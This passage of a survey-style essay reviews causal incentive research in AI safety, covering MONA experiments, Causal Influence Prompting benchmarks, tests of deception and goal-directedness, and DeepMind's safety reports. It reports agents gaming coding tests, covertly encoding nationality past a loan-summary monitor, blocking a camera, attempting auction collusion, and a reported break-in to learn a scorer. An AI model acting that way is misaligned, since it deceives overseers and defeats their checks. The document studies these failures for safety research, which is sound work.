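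Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left it room to improve by prompting it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. Without that prompt, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat. MONA did not, but it also taught the model nothing new. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA avoids a particular hack than that it is a good way to train a coding agent.

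In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor, again a language model, penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

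The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without using the applicant's nationality. The ordinary agents scored higher, although their summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. Performance dropped sharply for the ordinary agents but not for the MONA agents, so only the ordinary agents' decisions depended on nationality. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described the same finances in more doubtful terms when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

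This intervention directly checks for the kind of dependence that a response incentive concerns, much like testing whether a university's grade predictions would change with an applicant's race. It requires no theorem or access to the model's weights, but the experimenter must already suspect that nationality matters.

However, the loan experiment provides little evidence about approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality instead of mentioning it openly, probably because the model already tended to avoid discussing it before training. The summaries also remained useful under MONA even though nothing rewarded their usefulness. Lindner told Filan that this surprised the team. He pointed out that the applications were short and the summaries could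 be any length, so the agent could repeat whatever seemed relevant. He would expect some loss of performance with long applications and short summaries.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves no language model. An agent on a grid of 16 squares earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimises, from one to fifty. It began to cheat in this way once it looked far enough ahead for blocking the camera to increase its reward.

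They used the forecasts of a policy trained on a corrected reward as the approval signal, and added random noise to make them worse. Agents with noisier approval had to look further ahead to complete the task at all, but they could usually still complete it without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner found this surprisingly robust, but called random noise a fairly benign error. An overseer that systematically overrated the first step of a hack would be a harder test.

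The clearest figures come from a version with a neural network, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, supplies them. Heath, an independent researcher, confirmed the original contrast from the data that the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training. He then ran small pilots in which a learned classifier replaced the ideal approval. The last row gives the best of these:

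| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The lack of cheating in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's pilots ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the poor performance to too little training. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to discover how to get in two. Heath also did not replicate the coding and loan experiments.

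Farquhar and colleagues report one disappointing result. They built an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways to collude, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but always went back to competitive bidding, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers blame difficulties with the training set-up. They chose the other environments, by contrast, to make multi-step cheating likely.

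### What the approval may depend on

In the loan task, the cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried to make up for an overseer's poor forecasts by running a trial of what happens next. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting score as approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, though neither the summaries nor the decisions mentioned nationality.

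A causal diagram shows the failure as a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, which means there can be an instrumental control incentive on that decision. The path is absent if a human overseer scores the summary before anyone makes a decision. Engineers can enforce this order because they control what the overseer sees and when. That control is a much stronger reason to leave out an arrow than a guess about how posts affect people's opinions.

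The requirement that approval not depend on outcomes is harder to enforce when the overseer is a learned model. If a company trains an approval model on how earlier episodes turned out, the approval depends on outcomes again, just as the repaired recommender's click predictor can absorb the effects of earlier posts. The MONA paper therefore advises against using outcome information to build step-by-step rewards. At the safest end of the range it describes, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. At the other end, she watches the whole episode and passes back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

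Prediction markets lie somewhere between the two. Traders might notice that a summary conceals the applicant's nationality, predict a high score, and bid up the price without telling the overseer why, which would lead her to reward the hack. Filan argued that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee that a plan will score well but not that it will do so by bad means. If she foresaw neither, she would give the plan no credit, and if she foresaw both, she would disapprove of it. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely when a person works out the consequences herself.

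His reply is plausible for a loan summary. It is less reassuring when an agent proposes to set up a company or write another program, which was one of Filan's examples. A manager may not know how the program will achieve its target, even after correctly predicting that it will.

### The cost of short-sightedness

MONA agents almost by definition earn less measured reward than agents trained to maximise it. When the reward is a good measure of performance, they therefore perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who did not understand the move would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it.

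If approval comes from an expert's forecasts of how well she would do after each action, the MONA agent provably does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. The agent can do better, because judging a proposal is often easier than thinking of it. Lindner gave the example of research ideas that he recognises as excellent but would not have had himself.

The team has no comparable proof of safety, and Lindner said they had found no assumptions they were happy with that would yield a strong guarantee. A short-sighted agent can still take the first step of a hack by accident if that step looks good. A longer horizon does not always bring better results either. In Lindner's example, one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first route and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares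 −9 with 9, picks the second, and ends with −91.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. A chatbot can also flatter its users in a single step. Designers therefore have to choose steps short enough to check, but longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions. Lindner suggested having someone evaluate an agent's approach after perhaps an hour of work, instead of evaluating the result after a day.

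In 2025 the researchers thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of the time and did not recommend MONA for them. Lindner also said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because language-model agents were then too weak to learn much from long tasks. That obstacle has largely gone. Cheating by more recent models makes the method more relevant, but it is not evidence that the method would work on those models without unacceptable drawbacks.

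### Whether the diagrams guided MONA

The MONA paper contains a causal influence diagram and a theorem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through all later states to later rewards, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on all of those states and rewards. In MONA, the only utilities for a given action are its immediate reward and its approval. The agent can have an incentive to influence those two and the state they depend on, but not later states or rewards. The researchers point out that the agent may therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's consequences.

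The published evidence suggests that the diagram was used to explain the design after the main idea was in place. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a short-sighted agent is indifferent to its own future rewards, and they introduce the diagram to "formalize this observation". The proof consists of following arrows, and anyone who has removed later rewards from the training objective already knows the result. The acknowledgements thank Everitt for conversations about "applying" the framework to the team's work, but the paper does not describe any design choice that the diagram changed.

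When Filan asked where the idea came from, Lindner named Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, along with decoupled approval and process supervision, which rewards the steps of a solution as well as the answer. He did not mention causal diagrams. He said much of the early work was clearing up confusion about what these older proposals meant.

Causal incentive analysis nevertheless influenced MONA indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues call decoupled approval similar to their approach and say it came out of causal analyses of reward tampering. They also describe the repaired recommender, which uses predicted clicks, as a special case of MONA in which the environment provides no reward. The team clearly asked throughout what an agent could gain by influencing each part of its surroundings, but it is much harder to show that they would have built something different without the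 formalism.

### An agent that draws its own diagram

Causal influence diagrams have an unmistakable role in a method from the Korean university KAIST. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a diagram of its own task and consult it before acting. The method changes only the prompts and involves no training. It has three stages:

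1. The model reads the user's instruction and the list of available actions, then calls functions that add nodes and arrows to a diagram. The functions use PyCID, the software library from the Causal Incentives Working Group. A further function checks for structural errors such as cycles.
2. The program converts the diagram into text and adds it to the prompt. The model works out which node corresponds to its current stage and considers what its next action might cause.
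3. After each action, the model can revise the diagram to include what it has just seen.

In one test, a user asked an agent to share the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. An agent using an existing safety prompt said it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message anyway. The agent with the diagram had included a utility node called "Privacy Violation", and it asked for the user's consent first.

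In earlier work, an analyst normally draws a utility node to represent what a system was trained to pursue. Causal Influence Prompting instead instructs the model to include safety among its utilities, so the diagram represents what the agent should pursue. The model reads the diagram as a list of nodes and arrows, and no one applies the graphical criteria for incentives to it. The automatic check would pass a diagram that was well-formed but causally wrong.

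Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on three benchmarks. RedCode-Exec contains 4,050 cases in which a coding agent might run harmful code. They compared their method with a basic prompt and with the benchmark's own "safety-aware" prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of cases the agent refused, followed by the percentage in which the harmful code achieved its purpose:

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety-aware prompt | Causal Influence Prompting |
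|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 70 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 73 | 26 / 46 | 48 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 / 64 | 42 / 43 | 51 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 / 73 | 22 / 60 | 35 / 52 |

The improvement is consistent, but even the best of these agents successfully ran harmful code in about a third of cases. On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated Android phone, GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of 35 risky tasks, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that asked it to consider safety first. On AgentHarm, which includes requests for help with openly criminal activity such as drug dealing, GPT-4o gained 13 points, because the older prompt already produced many refusals.

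The method also helped agents resist instructions that an attacker had planted in messages or social media posts. Out of ten such attacks, GPT-4o resisted seven with the diagram and one without it, while Claude resisted ten with it and seven without. Gemini improved only from zero to one, and Qwen stayed at three. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes wrote the attacker's instructions into the diagram when they revised it, so a diagram that the agent maintains can be unreliable if the agent misreads its surroundings.

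The safer agents were somewhat less helpful. On the harmless phone tasks, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude fell by up to 14 per cent compared with the baselines, mainly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up there. The researchers still say that the method has no noticeable side effects such as over-refusal on this benchmark, which is generous. Scores also fell on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Some of those tasks are designed to look suspicious, such as buying distilled water on the dark web, and the researchers defend the refusals. Each action cost about three times as much in model fees, although on RedCode-Exec a cheaper model could write the diagrams with no loss of safety.

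### The diagram or the extra thought

An agent that draws and revises a diagram reasons more about risk than one that does not. The gains could come from the causal structure, or from requiring the agent to list dangers and reconsider them after every step. The baselines only partly control for this, because they include an instruction to think about safety but not the same number of calls or repeated chances to update a list of risks.

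Hahm and colleagues ran one relevant ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what the part contributes. They let the model draw an initial diagram but not revise it:

| GPT-4o's refusals | Diagram with revision | Diagram without revision |
|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| RedCode-Exec | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| AgentHarm | 86.9% | 85.2% |

On the phone tasks, the agent refused 28 times out of 35 (80.0 per cent) with revision and 13 times (37.1 per cent) without it. The older safety prompt produced about nine refusals. Most of the gain came from revision, which makes sense because many of the dangers appear only when the agent opens a message. But revision also gives the model an extra prompt to think about what it has just read, so a plain list of risks, updated just as often, might have done as well.

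On RedCode-Exec, the initial diagram accounts for almost all of the gain over the safety-aware prompt, 46 per cent compared with 31. This is the best evidence that drawing the diagram is useful in itself. But it does not isolate the effect of the arrows, because the instructions for drawing the diagram ask the model to name possible harms such as illegality and cybercrime.

A fairer comparison would give the same model the same number of calls and about as many words, but ask it to write and update its assessment of the risks in ordinary prose. A second version could keep the diagram but shuffle its arrows. If the model stayed about as safe in both, causal structure would explain little of the safety gain. The published ablation does not settle this. Newer models, which reason at length before they act, might benefit less from either the diagram or the prose assessment.

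### Measuring intention, deception and goals

The working group has also used its definitions to test language models. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention in causal models and uses the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. As in Carey's account, an intended outcome is part of the reason for the agent's choice. Suppose a model tells an investor that a company is sound. An experimenter could make it clear to the model that the investor will believe this whatever the model writes. If the model then stops vouching for the company, it was probably trying to make the investor believe that the company was sound.

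Experimenters can run the test without deciding whether a language model has a mind, but the model must interpret the altered scenario correctly and treat it as true. A model that changes its answer because the new prompt is confusing would look as if it had intentions. Experimenters also have to guess which outcome to guarantee.

The 2023 work on deception by Ward, Everitt and colleagues builds on the same notion. It defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. The experiments with language models concerned systems whose goal was to be judged truthful. Such a system can do well by repeating a judge's mistaken beliefs. The researchers report that their graphical results can be used to reduce deception in both reinforcement learning agents and language models. The models tested are now old, and their rates of deception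 are weak evidence about current models.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how well the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Researchers can apply it to a goal they specify or use it to search a set of possible goals. The experiments were small demonstrations of the algorithms and did not show how to apply the measure to a large language model, whose possible goals are much harder to list.

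In 2025 Everitt and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which examined how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. They measured a model's skill at the parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and estimated how well it could do the whole task if it used those skills fully. If the estimated success rate were, say, 90 per cent and the model achieved 60, the shortfall would be a sign of limited goal-directedness rather than limited ability.

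Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. A model that doesn't fully use its abilities may also fail to exploit some incentives, which bears on the assumption that agents are optimal. But the goals in these tests came from the prompt, and a model could put little effort into a user's request while persistently pursuing its grader's approval. The 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues on models' beliefs about their graders are therefore a valuable complement.

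### Changing a system and measuring one

Only three of these lines of work changed how a system behaved: MONA, Causal Influence Prompting and the experiments on reducing deception. MONA changed training and produced better programs and fairer loan decisions in environments designed for the purpose, but its central idea came mainly from outside this research program. Causal Influence Prompting takes its form entirely from causal influence diagrams, and its agents were generally safer on three benchmarks, two of them built by other researchers. It is uncertain whether the causal content produced that improvement.

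The tests of intention and the two measures of goal-directedness do not change the system, so their value depends on what a developer does with the results. For example, a developer might reject a training method that makes a model more inclined to mislead its graders. The loan experiment shows how testing and training can be combined. Changing the nationality on an application revealed a fault that the monitor had missed, and the same check then confirmed that a different training method had avoided it.

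## Use in AI laboratories and deployed systems

Google DeepMind is the most likely place for causal incentive analysis to have changed a real product, if it has changed one anywhere. Several of the method's inventors work there, and the company's safety researchers work closely with the teams developing its Gemini models. Its AGI safety team has published two accounts of its own work, about two years apart, which show where the method stands among the team's priorities.

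### DeepMind's reports on its own work

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named three "big bets" from the previous year and a half: amplified oversight (helping people judge the work of systems that may know more than they do), frontier safety (finding out whether models could cause catastrophic harm) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a network). Causal incentives were not among them.

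The team described causal incentives as a "long-running stream of research" and said it continued to inform safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as those based on process supervision. This is the team's clearest public claim that the research affects how it designs safety methods, but the claim does not mention a particular method or model. MONA, published the following year, fits the description, though causal analysis influenced it indirectly.

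The rest of Shah and colleagues' section on causality mostly described possible uses. They wrote that the algorithms for discovering agents could "in principle" reveal what a system is optimising for, and that the theorem about causal world models suggested some causal tools would apply to any sufficiently powerful agent. They also thought the work could help design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods. By contrast, when they discussed tests for dangerous capabilities, they reported having run them on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2.

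In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". It used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future risks. The researchers now think that current models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on today's models has a good chance of carrying over. They also want to be ready if a near-future Gemini model does that research itself.

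The two accounts describe the team's main areas as follows:

| Area | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into readable features | probes that help to prevent misuse of Gemini in production |
| Frontier safety | first version of Google's safety framework | a joint effort by many teams across Google |
| Monitoring | an area that needs investment | monitors built into agents that Google uses internally |
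| Amplified oversight | theory and experiments on debate between models | more work on debate, and MONA |
| Causal alignment | discovering agents, causal world models | a theorem about world models in general agents, tests of goal-directedness |

Shah and Farquhar say where Google's systems use the work on interpretability and monitoring, but they describe causal alignment only as research. Seven years after the first papers on causal alignment, they still hoped to develop it into "practical tools that can be applied to agentic systems".

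The aim of the causal work has also changed. In 2024 it was to find out how understanding incentives could help in designing safe systems. In 2026 it is to find out how much researchers can learn from experiments about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and the paragraph on causal alignment does not mention incentives. The researchers have moved from using a diagram of a system's situation to predict its behaviour towards measuring the properties of existing systems.

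Shah and Farquhar discuss MONA under amplified oversight, as an alternative to the usual strategy of strengthening the overseer. They say the team "explored" MONA but do not say that Google has trained any released model with it. These details are more informative than the heading, which is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

### A safety plan without the diagrams

Between the two reports, DeepMind published its overall plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the research they consider most important for a frontier AI company. Everitt, Kenton, Farquhar and Lindner, who knew the method well, were all core contributors, yet none of the plan's main headings concerns causal incentives. It cites MONA but not the papers in which Everitt, Carey and their colleagues introduced the diagrams and the graphical criteria.

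Reasoning about incentives is still important in the plan, particularly in a section on limiting how hard or how far ahead an agent optimises. These limits are meant to prevent an agent from exploiting a flawed reward even if nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training. Proposals include the "satisficer", which takes the first action that is good enough, and the "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best few per cent of actions. Shah and colleagues expect both to sacrifice too much performance. They are more hopeful about short-sighted training with approval, which they call the notable exception among methods otherwise untested on frontier systems. The test they have in mind is in the MONA paper, which used environments the researchers built themselves.

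The plan also discusses incentives in relation to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In the most developed kinds, developers argue that a model cannot cause serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. A more speculative kind would rely on showing that training does not reward harmful instrumental goals, such as gaining power or hiding mistakes, which would give some reason to trust the resulting model.

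A graphical criterion looks well suited to this argument because it can prove that an agent gains nothing by influencing a variable, and because a developer knows much more about its own training process than about users' opinions. But Shah and colleagues point out that a model may learn a goal that fits its training and then behave differently in new situations. The agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin had the same problem. This is a serious obstacle because it is unclear how anyone could show that the training had covered enough situations. Shah and colleagues say that an argument from incentives might not make a complete safety case, but could reduce reliance on other kinds of argument.

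The source cited on this point is a 2024 post by Roger Grosse on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which sketches parts of a safety case for more dangerous models. Arguments from training incentives therefore interest researchers at more than one company. But a developer can make such an argument without a causal diagram, so the citation is not evidence that Anthropic uses one.

### What public documents can establish

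The absence of causal diagrams from a company's public documents does not prove that nobody there used them, because a safety team has little reason to publish every sketch that leads to a design. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the DeepMind team's work on developing safeguards for severe risks is unpublished, as is its recent experimental work on debate. An engineer at any large developer could draw a causal diagram, notice a path from a model's answers to its grader's beliefs, and change the reward. The company might then report in the system card only that the new model flatters its graders less.

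The word "incentive" in a safety document is weak evidence that someone used causal influence diagrams. Engineers who have never seen such a diagram routinely ask what a reward will encourage. Shah and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding approval to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, five years before the first DeepMind papers on the diagrams. Convincing evidence would be more specific, such as a path that someone found in a diagram, the change they made because of it, and a measurement of the result.

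Causal analysis might also be useful in reviewing serious incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a test case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked.

In causal incentive analysis, the scoring rule can have value of information, because it affects the score and an agent that knew it could choose its actions accordingly. If breaking into a server might reveal the rule, then a path runs from the break-in through what the agent knows to its later actions and its score. The agent can then have an instrumental control incentive on what it knows, with the attack as the means. Everitt and colleagues said in their first paper that this kind of analysis shows which "information and influence points need extra protection", and a scoring rule is clearly one of them.

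It is less clear that the diagram would have helped to prevent the attack. Almost every test with a hidden marking scheme has the same structure, so the diagram would show that an incentive is possible in all of them, yet few end in a break-in. The evaluators could not have learned from it how hard these agents would try, or that a route to Hugging Face's systems was open, which is a matter of network security. A team that drew the diagram beforehand might have isolated the scorer more carefully, but people who set exams already know to keep the answers secure.

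### Uptake by other researchers

Causal influence diagrams have been used more for research than for engineering. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues said they were encouraged that several other groups had adopted the diagrams. One group had analysed whether an agent with modest goals would have an incentive to escape confinement. Another had explained how an agent could learn its reward function without being able to influence it, and a third had developed a way to make agents indifferent to human intervention. These are all theoretical questions about future systems, and Everitt and colleagues mention no deployed system in describing these three projects.

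The following year, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, included a section on agent incentives. It discusses them alongside a result by Miller and colleagues about classifiers that people try to game. For instance, a bank may want its credit score to encourage applicants to pay their debts on time, rather than just open more accounts because doing so raises their score. Miller and colleagues showed that designing such a classifier requires causal inference, since the bank must know which changes would make someone more creditworthy. The section shows that other academics regard incentive analysis as part of causal machine learning, but it summarises the work of Everitt and colleagues and does not report an application.

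Hahm and colleagues developed Causal Influence Prompting with support from the Korean government, and it came closer to practical use. It shows that people outside the original group can build with PyCID, but it is not evidence that any company has adopted the method.

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, the economists Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend structural causal influence models to represent the economics of computing systems. Their additions include limits on what an agent may choose and inputs whose values the modeller leaves open. They also let modellers build a large model out of smaller ones.

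One example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Suppose she has 100 dollars, spends 60 and saves 40. At 5 per cent interest her savings grow to 42 dollars, and in the second period she spends that and whatever she has earned since, because there is no third period to save for. Her only real choice is how much to spend in the first period, since how much she saves and how much she spends later follow from it. Her savings are the only link between the two periods, so an analyst can solve the second period for every possible level of savings and then use the answers to solve the first.

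This could be useful for incentive analysis as well. Many teams work on a large recommender, and no single person is likely to know all the arrows in its diagram. If each team could model its own part and state exactly what passes between the parts, the whole diagram would be easier to assemble and check. Benthall and Lujan also let a model include an agent's memory and the cost of using it. Standard models of an agent with incomplete information assume that it forms its beliefs rationally, but real systems often don't.

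Their framework so far covers only a single agent. They have released software, scikit-agent, and expect the framework to be useful for simulating public policy, designing information systems and building "digital twins", which are detailed models of real infrastructure. Their account of earlier work that combined causal models with models of agents covers reward tampering, proxies for protected categories, recommenders that polarise their users, and definitions of deception and manipulation. Everything it lists is a model, a definition or a proposed design, not a system in use.

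*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) is especially informative because its author works in industry, as a chief scientist at the carmaker Geely, and wants to give AI agents better incentives. It concerns personal assistants that keep an account, a mailbox and a memory for months. Su knows the work of Everitt and colleagues but sets it aside as "descriptive", because it identifies the incentives a system already has. Su wants a mechanism that a company can install, and borrows one from the economic theory of employment contracts. An assistant would gain a larger model, more time to think or wider permissions if it did well in checked tasks, and lose them if it did badly.

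Replacing actual clicks with predicted clicks is a design change motivated by the diagram, so "descriptive" is not quite a fair label for causal incentive analysis. The analysis also overlaps with Su's approach more than Su suggests. Su counts a reward as an incentive only if the agent's policy takes it into account when choosing what to do, which is close to the condition for a response incentive. But Su also proposes measuring how much behaviour changes when the reward changes. A product team needs that measurement, and the graphical criteria do not provide it.

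The evidence for Su's alternative is also limited. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources task by task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. The gain may have little to do with incentives, because a larger model with more time to think would probably do better anyway. The policy also scores worse on Su's own measure, successes per unit of cost. At 4.8 times the cost, even a system that always succeeds scores better only if the cheaper system succeeds less than about 21 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 4.8). The evidence for longer-term effects comes from a simulation, and Su leaves deployment in a real product to future work.

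### Why so little has reached production

Causal incentives were already outside the DeepMind team's big bets in 2024, when the method was five years old and the team still favoured more conceptual research. DeepMind's later turn towards production therefore explains little about why the method was not a priority.

An older preference for methods that can be adopted quickly matters more. In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues say it is plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training process, and they favour areas that already have experimental support. Path-specific objectives fit neither criterion well, since they require a new training objective and their support comes from small simulations. The preference explains less about the diagrams themselves, because drawing one takes an afternoon and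 changes nothing in the training process. A team that found diagrams useful could use them on any timetable.

Causal incentive research has not yet produced a tool that product teams already need, and the history of interpretability at DeepMind suggests that this has limited its use. Sparse autoencoders, unlike causal incentives, were among the team's big bets and received a large share of its attention. Shah and Farquhar report that the results on practical tasks were mostly negative, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Part of that effort went into probes, which read a model's internal activity and can help detect misuse. Google had an immediate need for this, and the probes reached production even though they required changes to many parts of its infrastructure.

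The program's tests of goal-directedness are the best candidate for practical use. Shah and Farquhar say that rough numerical measures of difficult concepts can be very valuable because they let people make many decisions that would otherwise require an expert. A goal-directedness score could be such a measure. A graphical criterion, by contrast, requires an expert to draw the diagram and shows only whether an incentive is possible.

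Carey's explanation that designers seldom know enough about the causal structure is convincing for recommenders. There is also an organisational difficulty, because the DeepMind team's job is to work on existential risk from AI, and the engineers responsible for improving recommenders may never have heard of an instrumental control incentive.

Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation for language models, at least in training, because engineers wrote the training code and know which rewards count towards which actions. They could have drawn the diagram for MONA correctly from the start. The risk of less capable agents is more likely to be holding MONA back. Shah and colleagues warn that a naive version of short-sighted training might produce agents that cannot plan ahead, and planning ahead is much of what customers want from an agent. Approval is meant to restore that ability, but nobody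 has published a measurement of how well it does so in a frontier model on realistic tasks.

The benefit is also hard to demonstrate in any particular case because, as Shah and colleagues note, short-sighted training is most useful where an overseer would not notice the problem. In the loan experiment, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the link with nationality. A company that trained a coding agent with MONA would see slower progress on its charts but would have no record of the tricks the agent never learned, whereas a monitor that catches cheating produces a list of incidents to show management.

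Labs may also have absorbed the ideas without using the diagrams. The 2024 statement about process supervision supports this, as does the 2025 plan, which uses incentive reasoning throughout its discussion of short-sighted training and cites a paper on tampering incentives that Everitt co-wrote. Someone who has spent years drawing these diagrams may see, without drawing one, that a reward creates a path through the grader's beliefs. If so, the method has had more influence than the published record shows.

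This explanation would fit almost any record. The same reasoning about approval and short-sightedness was available from Christiano and others, so a document that mentions incentives without a diagram could reflect either their work or causal incentive analysis. Only the people who made the decisions could say which influenced them. Lindner's account of MONA's origins did not mention causal diagrams. That does not rule out a less visible influence on his colleagues, several of whom had worked on the diagrams for years, but his account is the most direct testimony available about the method most likely to have benefited from them.

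## Where researchers think the work is most useful

The scarcity of deployed applications is less damaging if the main purpose of causal incentive analysis is to help people think clearly about AI systems. In a reply to a reader, Everitt called "conceptual clarification" the primary value of the work on causal influence diagrams, because influence, incentives, agency and many other AI safety concepts build on causality. He added that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist for inferring causes from data.

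Carey hopes that designers will also use the concepts as specifications. Other members of the group have emphasised developing a theory of agency, or auditing systems for safety and fairness. These hopes are compatible, but they call for different research and would fail in different ways.

### Clearer concepts

If Everitt is right, the difficulty of drawing an accurate diagram matters less, because even a mistaken diagram can reveal a disagreement. But almost any formal description clarifies something, so a fair test is whether people have noticed things in the diagrams that they had missed in words.

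In 2019, Everitt and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the main proposals for safe AGI by drawing them in one notation. They asked how reward modelling differs from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), another way for an AI system to learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, a model learns from people's feedback and then supplies the system's reward. In CIRL, a person and the system act in the same environment and pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system never sees its reward, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does.

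For an imaginary household robot that makes drinks, the main arrows under reward modelling are:

- owner's preferences → owner's feedback → later rewards
- robot's actions → owner's feedback → later rewards

Under CIRL they are:

- owner's preferences → rewards
- owner's preferences → owner's actions → drinks served → rewards
- robot's actions → drinks served → rewards

Under reward modelling, the robot can have an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, and might flatter its owner into giving higher ratings. Under CIRL, flattery gains it nothing, because the rewards depend directly on what she wants. The diagrams also make it easy to see that both approaches assume nothing influences the owner's preferences, since no arrow leads into them. But a real robot might change those preferences by getting her used to whichever drink is easiest to make.

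When Everitt and colleagues asked forum readers whether the diagrams were helpful, one replied that the boxes contain much more information about an AI system than the connections between them. The reader also found the diagrams hard to compare because they divided different systems up in different ways, and gave CIRL and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as an example. In IDA, a user answers a hard question by combining a weaker system's answers to easier ones, and a stronger system learns from the result.

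Everitt and colleagues answered that the proposals were hard to compare. CIRL specifies little about how the system should infer preferences, whereas IDA includes a fairly detailed training method, and drawing the diagrams makes this difference noticeable. The reader accepted the point. Noticing such differences is a real but modest gain in clarity.

The objection about the boxes is harder to answer. Everitt and colleagues left the reward model out of their diagram of reward modelling to keep the diagram simple. But much of the danger is that this model will learn the wrong lesson from the feedback, perhaps to reward drinks that look good rather than taste good, and the arrows would be the same whether or not it did.

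The work on reward tampering is stronger evidence that the diagrams are useful. An agent can tamper by rewriting its reward function, influencing the people who train it, or distorting the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers had developed several remedies without formal causal analysis, and that all of them work by cutting causal links.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each clean room but could rewrite its reward function to award 1,000 points for doing nothing. One remedy is for the robot to predict each plan's outcome and score it with its current reward function. Cleaning five rooms then scores 5, and rewriting the function scores 0 because the rooms stay dirty.

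This remedy has two drawbacks. If the owners plan to start rewarding quiet tomorrow, the robot ignores the change today and may begin a noisy job that it abandons tomorrow. It also has no incentive to find out whether its owners want something else. An agent that scores outcomes by its owners' actual preferences, as in CIRL, benefits from learning those preferences, but it has to infer them and may get them wrong. Everitt and colleagues think the better choice will probably depend on the context, and that combining the two might work better than either alone.

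By the completeness theorem, a remedy that works for all numerical values in the model must remove the path from the agent's decision through the reward function to its utility. It is therefore less surprising than it looks that every remedy cuts a link. The more useful finding is which link each remedy cuts and what drawbacks that has.

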